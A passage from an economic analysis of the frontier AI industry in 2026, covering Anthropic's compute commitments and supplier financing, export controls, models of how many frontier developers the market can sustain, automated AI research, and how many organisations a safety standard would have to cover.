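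The suppliers' shares give them little formal control. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that $8 billion of Amazon's loans are converting into non-voting shares. The suppliers have more influence through the terms of their funding. Amazon's credit facility becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing to Anthropic, and Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to Anthropic's use of their equipment. A developer that depends on such funding can't easily switch to a cheaper chip.

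Anthropic's public listing slightly reduced this dependence, because the company can spend the money it raised with any supplier. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $26 billion of that money came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. All six make or sell things that Anthropic needs.

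### How much computing has Anthropic promised to buy?

Published totals range from $417 billion to $901 billion. They differ mainly in whether they include chip leases, deals that Anthropic can cancel, and capacity it only expects to buy.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements signed since the end of 2025, lasting 1 to 20 years |
| $475 billion | Cloud deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
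| $518 billion | Deals in a September draft with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Deals in an October draft, including some still under negotiation |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal the public prospectus names with an amount |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November, for purchases and leases to 2045 |
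| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total on 10 November |

UA.News says Anthropic had signed the $417 billion of agreements by 31 December 2025, while Hindustan Times says it signed them after that date. Hindustan Times is almost certainly right, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses the larger total that includes the capacity for 2028 to 2031.

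Kahn's $475 billion figure leaves out $161.2 billion of rent for TPUs that Anthropic leases through the chip company Broadcom. The $518 billion figure that Reuters reported includes this rent but leaves out Nscale and Lambda. For the deal with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, it also uses an earlier version worth up to $84.5 billion instead of $120.5 billion. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) breaks down the October draft, which added Nscale, Lambda and up to $150 billion of deals that were not yet final.

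Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up guaranteed minimums, maximums and estimates, so IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating $807 billion as a fixed debt. Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing and filled it in a week later. The $895.4 billion probably exceeds the earlier sums because it includes smaller deals and long leases. The named deals end by 2036, but some leases run for twenty years. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the latest figure, $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027.

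The $900.9 billion is the best measure of the overall scale. Over the next year or two, the $70.7 billion matters more.

### Can the same contracts deter rivals and ruin the buyer?

Long contracts can keep rivals out in two ways. First, while chips are scarce, rivals cannot use capacity that Anthropic has reserved. Second, a company that has already promised to pay for its capacity has a strong reason to keep using it, even if it must sell its services at low prices. Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) analyses this second effect.

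Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour on a chip costs $2. A developer that has signed a contract for the chip owes $1.70 of this whether or not it uses the chip, and pays the other 30 cents, for electricity and upkeep, only when the chip is running. It therefore does better to sell the hour at any price above 30 cents than to leave the chip idle. A newcomer without a contract has to expect at least $2 an hour to cover its costs, so it will probably stay out if it foresees a price war.

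Only contracts that a company can't escape have this second effect. Reuters reports that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or due regardless of use. Anthropic, for example, has to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, but it can leave its SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The contracts that deter newcomers can also bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue grows too slowly. The table compares the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 with Anthropic's revenue over the same year, starting from its revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September 2026.

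| Revenue growth each quarter | Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Payments due, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 82% |
| 20% | $109 billion | 65% |
| 47% (as in the third quarter of 2026) | $195 billion | 36% |

Computing costs were 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep these payments at that share of revenue, Anthropic would need to increase its revenue by about 27 per cent a quarter. This is slower than its third-quarter growth but would still almost triple quarterly revenue within a year. The comparison is approximate because payments can fall due before or after the costs appear in the accounts, and Anthropic may buy more computing at short notice.

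A bad year would not bankrupt the company immediately. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sales in November added roughly $100 billion. At next year's rate, this would cover the payments for about three and a half years. But payments will rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will eventually average $103 billion a year.

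Anthropic's total commitments to suppliers are about 65 times the $13.8 billion of future revenue it had under contract at the end of September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a company goes bankrupt if it buys computing for tenfold annual growth and grows only fivefold.

Suppliers have taken on some of this risk. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

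Anthropic can also pay some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom at 9 per cent interest. If it misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Each dollar of debt would then buy about $1.18 worth of shares, so Anthropic's other shareholders would lose most when business was already going badly.

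After a collapse, lenders would sell or rent the chips to somebody else, probably at a discount. Contracts that make entry harder in 2026 could therefore make it much cheaper a few years later.

### Two uses of a strong position

OpenAI's treatment of Cursor shows how a developer can use control of its models against an application company. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November.

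Losing OpenAI's models hurts Cursor because its customers like to choose between suppliers. Cursor will probably survive, since it also offers other companies' models and has built its own on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI also loses Cursor's payments. Refusing to supply a customer is very effective only when no other developer sells a similar model, and at the frontier at least two others usually do.

Nvidia instead bought a strong position. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Azoulay and colleagues had described Hugging Face as important to open development because it offers shared tools, trained models and public rankings.

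Nvidia has a reason to want open models to do well, because everyone who runs one needs chips. Its promise to leave the site open fits this interest. But it could also make the site's tools work best on its own chips, and rival chip makers would have trouble building a replacement with as many users. The purchase gives Nvidia some influence over how open models spread, even though it doesn't lead any ranking of AI models.

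### How much have export controls slowed China?

A government can block rivals' access to an asset when no company could do so by itself. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on the theory that developers without enough chips can't train leading models.

The first version of the rules had a large gap. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip that complied because it had slower connections, and sold it in China until the United States tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Goldstein and Salib use V3 as their main example of cheap imitation, because it outperformed the original GPT-4 and its final training run cost just over $5 million. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries.

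But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train V4 on Huawei's processors suggests that Chinese chips were still a poor substitute two years later.

We can estimate how much a chip shortage should matter. If training compute at the frontier grows 3.9-fold a year and methods become three times more efficient, the frontier advances by a factor of 11.7 a year. A developer with equally good methods and 16 times less computing, which is the ratio 80,000 Hours estimates between the United States and China, would trail by:

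ln 16 / ln 11.7 ≈ 1.13 years, or 13 to 14 months

This happens to match ChinaTalk's estimate of how far Chinese developers would lag if they could not follow American work so closely, which is about twice their actual lag. A shortage of computing power therefore seems to hold them back considerably, even though they can learn from the leaders.

Export controls caused only part of that shortage. Chinese companies have also spent much less. Alibaba, for example, promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, although it later said it would spend more. Anthropic owes its suppliers more than $53 billion in the next year.

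Open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of only about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so export controls had no obvious effect for almost three years. The lag grew in 2026, as training runs became larger and American developers acted against distillation. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by a few months. The effect could become much larger, because the United States tightened the rules again in November 2026. But Corrigan points out that controls also give China a strong incentive to find ways around them, and a successful Chinese chip industry would remove most of the protection they provide.

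Controls are much less useful against someone who only wants to run a finished model, since that takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Who is really protected?

Owners of chips and data centres are better protected than developers. SpaceX is the clearest example. Its Grok models have not kept up with the best, yet Anthropic may pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company. A developer with a mediocre model and no chips to rent out would have had no comparable source of income.

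But infrastructure owners also depend on developers, especially when few customers can use their equipment. A rating agency analyst told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to another customer than Nvidia's processors, because fewer companies can use them. This makes TPUs closer to what Teece calls a specialised asset. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion on the October deal alone. Suppliers therefore have good reasons to keep Anthropic in business, even if they would like a larger share of its revenue.

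Google is in the strongest position. It designs its own chips, runs a large cloud business, reaches billions of people through Search and Android, and owns a large part of Anthropic. It can profit whether customers choose Gemini or Claude. But these assets have not put its models ahead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so they protect Google's profits far better than its position among frontier developers.

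## How many frontier developers can the market support?

The market can probably support two to four frontier developers, which is about as many as it has now. Growing sales won't make room for many more, because developers spend more on research as the market grows. One company could end up alone at the frontier if AI systems sped up AI research so much that nobody else could catch up, but there was little sign of this by the end of 2026.

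### How many developers can cover their costs?

A developer has to pay for research and training out of what it earns on sales, and each new competitor reduces those earnings. Suppose customers spend S dollars a year on frontier models whatever the price, so that halving the price doubles the amount they use. Economists call this *unit-elastic demand*, and Demirer and colleagues' estimate, based on data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, is close to it. Suppose also that *n* equal developers sell the same product. Each decides how much to supply, which fits an industry that reserves its computing years ahead, and the price P settles where customers buy everything the developers supply.

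If the developers supply Q units in total, the price is S/Q. A developer that sells *q* units, at a running cost of *c* each, earns q(S/Q − c). By selling one more unit it gains that unit's price but pushes down the price of all its other units. Its best output is therefore where:

P × (1 − q/Q) = c

With *n* equal developers, q/Q is 1/n, so each keeps 1/n of the price as its margin. Each has revenue of S/n and so earns S/n² before its fixed cost F, the yearly bill for research and training. New developers enter as long as S/n² is larger than F, and entry stops near:

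n = √(S/F)

The table shows the case where customers spend $200 billion a year and each developer's fixed cost is $10 billion.

| Developers | Margin per dollar of sales | Earnings before fixed cost, each | Profit or loss, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 cents | $50.0 billion | +$40.0 billion |
| 3 | 33 cents | $22.2 billion | +$12.2 billion |
| 4 | 25 cents | $12.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 5 | 20 cents | $8.0 billion | –$2.0 billion |

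With spending of $200 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion, the market supports four developers. If spending quadruples to $800 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it supports eight, and a ninth would lose only a little money. The number of developers only about doubles because margins fall as more of them compete. If the fixed cost also quadruples, the number stays at four.

Rough figures for late 2026 give a slightly lower number. Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of around $130 billion a year, and in early 2026 Anthropic was spending about $19 billion a year on research. The formula gives √(130/19), or about 2.6 developers. This estimate leaves out Google's sales and assumes that every developer spends as much as Anthropic.

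Competition also seems weaker than the formula assumes. With three developers, each should keep 33 cents of every dollar of revenue after running costs, but Anthropic kept about 66 cents after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If every developer kept 66 cents and had an equal share of the market, the market could support four, though a fourth competitor would probably reduce the margin.

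Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the differences between real models. If models were identical, computing was plentiful and developers competed directly on price, two developers would be enough to push the price down to the cost of running the models. Neither could then pay for research, and only one would survive. Differences between models and the shortage of chips both help prevent this.

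Some developers also don't have to cover their costs from sales. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits, and a government may support a national developer that loses money. Governments can also raise the number of developers by keeping foreign ones out. If this split the $200 billion market into one of $150 billion and one of $50 billion, the larger would support three developers and the smaller two, making five instead of four.

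### Do research budgets grow with the market?

The number of survivors depends heavily on whether F stays the same while S grows. The economist John Sutton examined this question in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, technology largely fixes the cost of entry. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and a country with more customers has room for more plants. In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and a larger market makes it worth spending more. Sutton calls such spending an *endogenous sunk cost*. It is endogenous because firms choose the amount, and sunk because they can't get the money back.

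He compared 20 food and drink industries across six large economies. Industries that sold plain products, such as salt, tended to be less concentrated in larger markets, but industries that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in large ones.

Extending the free-entry calculation shows why. Let each developer also choose its model's quality, and suppose that making a model 1 per cent better costs β per cent more in research. If customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, a 1 per cent better model raises a developer's earnings by 1 per cent of 2S(n − 1)²/n³, while it adds 1 per cent of βF to its costs. Developers keep spending until these are equal. Free entry still requires F = S/n², and combining the two conditions gives:

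n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

In this formula, the number of developers the market can support doesn't depend on how much customers spend. There is room for two developers if β = 1, three if β = 2.7, and four if β = 4.5. A larger market only makes each developer spend more. Nobody seems to have measured β for AI models, so the formula can't predict the number of developers, but it shows how that number could stay small in a huge market.

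Training budgets seem to behave roughly like this. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) put OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of everyone else in February 2024. The market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone now sell about 40 times as much. If research still cost what it did then, the square-root formula would predict about a dozen frontier developers, but there are three.

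Growth rates support a similar conclusion. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate for AI companies' revenue, with exceptions such as Anthropic. If S and F both triple each year, *n* doesn't change.

Anthropic's accounts seem to contradict this, because its revenue has grown much faster than its spending on computing. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese article on the prospectus, reports that computing cost 1,056 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 160 per cent in 2025. It gives 48 per cent for the first half of 2026, but that figure matches the second quarter alone, and the half-year share was 55 per cent.

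However, Anthropic spent over $400 million on computing in 2023, against revenue of only $41 million, because it was building models for customers it expected to have later. When a young company bases its budget on expected sales, its spending far exceeds its current revenue at first, and the ratio falls as the customers arrive. Anthropic's commitments are still based on expected revenue, since Understanding AI estimates that it needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its computing bill grew by 77 per cent and its revenue by 47 per cent, so the ratio rose. Part of that bill paid for serving customers and for expensive capacity at short notice, so one quarter doesn't prove that the long-term fall in the ratio has ended.

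Sutton's argument also requires that developers improve quality mainly by spending on research, rather than by spending more on each answer. Reasoning models weaken this condition because they perform better when they use more computing on a question. If most quality came from this extra computing, a small developer could offer it too and charge customers for it. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on research as on serving paying customers, so quality still seems to depend mostly on fixed costs.

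### Do economies of scale lead to a monopoly?

Vipra and Korinek expect the frontier to stay concentrated because of *economies of scale*, where the average cost falls as a firm sells more. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million, and OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, which was thought to be close to the cost of running it. To cover both costs, a developer would have had to charge 13 cents per 1,000 tokens if it sold a trillion tokens, but only 3.1 cents if it sold 100 trillion.

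They also point to *economies of scope*, the savings from using one product for many purposes. The same model can edit a letter, check a program and plan a holiday. A developer that sells only to hospitals has to cover similar basic training costs from a much smaller market, unless it adapts somebody else's model.

Vipra and Korinek correctly expected intense competition behind the frontier, since older models are cheaper to build. In their comparison, Anthropic's best model ranked sixth, below models from Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI. Anthropic has since reached the top and the other three have not, so concentration at the frontier evidently didn't protect the firms that were then at or near it.

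Economies of scale explain why there are few frontier developers, but not why there should be only one. A market usually has to *tip* before only one is left, meaning that a lead produces a larger lead until everyone else gives up. User data doesn't seem to have this effect, as OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT suggests. Revenue is more likely to have it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models, and they consider it obvious that this already happens at individual companies.

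This effect is weaker because developers also spend investors' money. OpenAI lost roughly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and still released a leading model that autumn. As long as investors believe that a developer can regain first place, its rivals can't deprive it of funds by selling more. Relying on investors would be harder if costs kept tripling. Vipra and Korinek thought a trillion-dollar model by 2030 was not inconceivable. If each developer had to spend that much every year, customers would, by the free-entry formula, have to spend $9 trillion a year to support three of them.

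The competition for chips also favours the richest companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that many of its competitors for computing power have "significantly greater financial resources than us". If money tips the market towards one company, that company is therefore more likely to be Google than Anthropic.

### Could models become a utility?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects many suppliers to sell similar models at little more than running cost. He thinks models are becoming a commodity and running them is becoming infrastructure, like electricity. Most of the profit would then go to companies that build applications on the models.

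Grogan argues that anyone can collect training data because most of it comes from the public internet. He also cites DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei had projected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier models of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI also got a better model in GPT-5 than in GPT-4.5, with less initial training compute. Grogan concludes that spending on large training runs no longer gives a developer lasting protection from competitors.

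He also thinks the high costs were partly artificial. When a cloud company invests in a developer that rents its machines, some of the investment comes back to it as revenue. Both sides have a reason to welcome high spending, because it makes the developer look harder to copy and supports a higher valuation.

The DeepSeek comparison is weaker than it looks because the $6 million covers only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that just 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into such runs. R1 also matched an existing model, while Amodei was talking about future ones.

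GPT-5 is better evidence, because it was at the frontier when it came out. But OpenAI replaced part of the initial training with reinforcement learning and other later training, which also cost money before the first sale. The number of developers the market can support depends on the whole research budget, which at Anthropic was 60 per cent of revenue.

Circular financing still happens, but it no longer explains most of the spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost twice its total computing bill.

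Prices are the clearest evidence against Grogan's view of models as a commodity. If models were a commodity, serving them would earn almost nothing, yet Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models. Grogan's view fits older models much better, because their prices have fallen quickly.

Even in Grogan's version, the comparison with electricity also leaves open who would pay to train new models. If every company sold at running cost, sales wouldn't cover the cost of training the next model. The money would have to come from another source, such as a government, a chip maker that wants more demand for its chips, or a company like Google that earns its money elsewhere. There could then be hundreds of companies that run models and only two or three that train new ones.

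### Could automated research produce a single winner?

The best argument for a single winner is that the developer with the best AI can use it to do AI research, improve its models faster than its rivals, and then use those better models for further research. A lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it.

Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that closing the loop is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may overstate what Anthropic's managers believe. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)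 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't check the result.

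Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates are based on people's own impressions.

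Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback has to be before AI progress speeds up by itself, without more people or chips. They measure capability on Epoch's index and multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of training have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in one has gone with the same increase in the other. The value is about 1.
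- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** When training becomes 2.7 times more efficient, the score rises by about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more productive research becomes for each extra point.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. That requires each extra point to make research more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the figure at about 9 per cent, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. The product is then roughly 0.6, so each improvement leads to further but smaller improvements, which eventually fade out. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and could pass the threshold soon.

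Their conclusion of "not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but it is fragile. They assume that training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of 10 times. That estimate would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would already exceed. On the other hand, research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

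Several bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration after it starts. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others, so that progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Or it may become excellent at tasks a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, but improve little at the broader work customers pay for. In that case the leading developer could make rapid technical progress without gaining much commercial advantage.

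### When would the leader's gap widen?

A self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself produce a single winner, because rivals could accelerate too. The outcome depends on whether the leader's better AI widens its lead faster than the follower can close it.

Let G be the gap between them, in points on a capability index. Each month the leader gains *d* points on the follower for ordinary reasons, such as having more chips. It also gains *a* points for every point it is ahead, because better AI speeds up its research. The follower closes a share *k* of the gap each month by studying the leader's models, hiring its staff and reading its papers. Next month's gap is:

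G + d + (a − k) × G

If *k* is larger than *a*, the gap settles at d/(k − a). Otherwise it grows for as long as these conditions last.

Suppose the gap starts at 8 points, very roughly a lag of six or seven months at recent rates. The other values, 0.8 points for *d* and 10 per cent for *k*, are invented.

| Leader's monthly gain per point of lead (*a*) | Gap now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
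|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 10% | 8 | 18 | 27 | 37 |
| 15% | 8 | 27 | 61 | 123 |

At 5 per cent, automated research eventually doubles the gap but doesn't make it permanent, while at 15 per cent the follower soon falls too far behind to catch up. A fairly small change in either rate can therefore determine whether a market has several leaders or one, and nobody has measured these rates well.

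Selling models to the public reduces the leader's advantage, because competitors can use the leader's best AI for their own research if the terms allow it or nobody notices. The advantage then depends on how much better the leader's private AI is than the best AI others can buy. A developer that wanted a permanent lead would therefore have another reason to keep its best models private, despite the lost sales.

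Automation could also make catching up harder. Discoveries that AI agents make inside one company don't leave with an employee who resigns, and the company has no need to publish them. But a follower's agents could become better at working out how the leader's models function, so automation could either raise or lower *k*.

Events in 2026 suggest that *a* was still small compared with *k*, at least among the leaders. While Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising quickly, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI. After the release of Opus 5.5, he considered Anthropic clearly ahead again, at least until OpenAI released its next models. If automated research had already given the leader a decisive advantage, the lead would probably not have changed so easily.

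### One dominant firm, a few rivals or many equals?

| Market structure | What would cause it | What observers would see |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm | Automated research widens the lead faster than rivals can copy | One developer stays first on private tests for a year or more, its lead grows, and it can raise prices without losing many customers |
| A few rivals | Research budgets rise with sales, but knowledge keeps spreading | First place keeps changing hands, research stays a large share of revenue, and followers remain several months behind |
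| Many near-equal suppliers | More spending stops producing clearly better models | Open-weight models match the best closed ones on private tests within weeks, and the margin on serving customers collapses |

The evidence from late 2026 best fits a market with a few rival developers. The leading developer changes often, Anthropic's margins are high, and the best Chinese models are six to seven months behind the leaders. If the Chinese developers fell further behind, that would not be evidence of a single winner as long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed close to one another.

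With so few companies, chance also affects how many remain. Anthropic warns investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A failed training run or funding round could reduce three frontier developers to two, even if the market could support four. A replacement would need tens of billions of dollars and probably several years, since Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier when models were far cheaper to build. The number is therefore more likely to fall suddenly than to rise suddenly, unless a company that already has the money and chips, such as Meta, catches up.

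## How many organisations would have to meet a safety standard?

A safety standard for advanced AI might have to apply to three companies, about a dozen, or thousands of organisations. Covering three would be enough for dangers that arise only at the frontier, but the standard must cover every holder of a dangerous model if any one of them could cause the harm.

### What do the existing counts include?

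| Who is counted | Number | Date | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier | 3 | December 2026 | Followers about half a year behind |
| Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | Mid-2025 | Developers whose computing outsiders underestimate |
| Large developers under California's SB 53 | 5 to 7 (rough estimate) | Late 2026 | Developers with smaller sales |
| Developers under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Probably much the same companies | Late 2026 | Probably developers with smaller sales |
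| Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | Mid-2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Companies with a published frontier safety policy | 12 | December 2025 | Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Signatories of the EU code of practice | 22 | September 2026 | Meta and all Chinese developers |
| Model providers that the EU asked about training data | More than 30 | August 2026 | Providers that had already published a summary |
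| Organisations able to run the open-weight model GLM-5.3 | Unknown, probably thousands | November 2026 | Those without the hardware |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to National Law Review, SB 53's most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

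SB 53 covers "only a handful of actors", according to Brookings. In 2026 it very probably covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, and it may cover Amazon and Microsoft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same definitions. Illinois's SB 315 probably adds few companies, since developers of this size sell in every state.

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. California's legislators first set the revenue limit at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, took in less than a tenth of the final limit in 2024, yet its model GLM-5.3 later built working attacks on Firefox.

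Compute is a better guide, but most developers don't publish how much they use. Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and training data where it can, and otherwise from test scores. Estimates from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models from 12 developers as above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are above the European threshold.

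Estimates of a single model's training compute can differ widely. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, while Mertens and colleagues used an estimate about 60 times higher.

Epoch's list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is not generally considered a leading AI developer, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, although CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, which would be more reliable than outside estimates, but no list seems to be public yet.

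Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but only 21 in the September copy of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Between those two lists, eight lesser-known companies left and one joined, while the large developers stayed. Neither of these two lists counts xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

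The code commits fewer than 22 companies to safety measures, because its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, still have to obey the AI Act.

Separately, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published such a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had promised a policy but not published one by December 2025, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu. The other two of the 20, IBM and Samsung, had published different kinds of documents.

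Publishing a policy is also much easier than meeting a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these policies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent.

The largest official count is of companies subject to much lighter duties. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish these summaries applies to general-purpose models well below the systemic-risk threshold.

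### How does falling cost add to the number?

More organisations can become capable of building a dangerous model without the leaders losing their place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing, its model's performance is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on chip prices, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on training methods. Both improve over time, so replication costs fall, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But any budget also buys a better model over time. They call this the *performance effect*, and it helps the leaders as much as anyone.

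If a dangerous ability appears at a fixed level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has a far better model. Its lead grows if it increases its budget faster than the others, as leading developers have done.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks by overseeing the largest spenders, but only for a time. While these companies keep their lead, they can use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

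An invented example shows how fast the number could grow. Suppose matching today's best model costs $1 billion, 20 organisations can spend that much, and 80 (including those 20) can spend $100 million. If the replication cost falls fourfold a year, it reaches $100 million after ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. By then the number of organisations able to match the model has quadrupled from 20 to 80. The table is based on the assumption that each further tenfold fall in cost quadruples the number again.

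| Time from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Organisations able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 20 |
| 1 year | $250 million | 46 |
| 20 months | $100 million | 80 |
| 2 years | $63 million | 106 |
| 3 years | $16 million | 245 |

At the fastest estimates of progress in training methods, a tenfold fall would take only about nine months.

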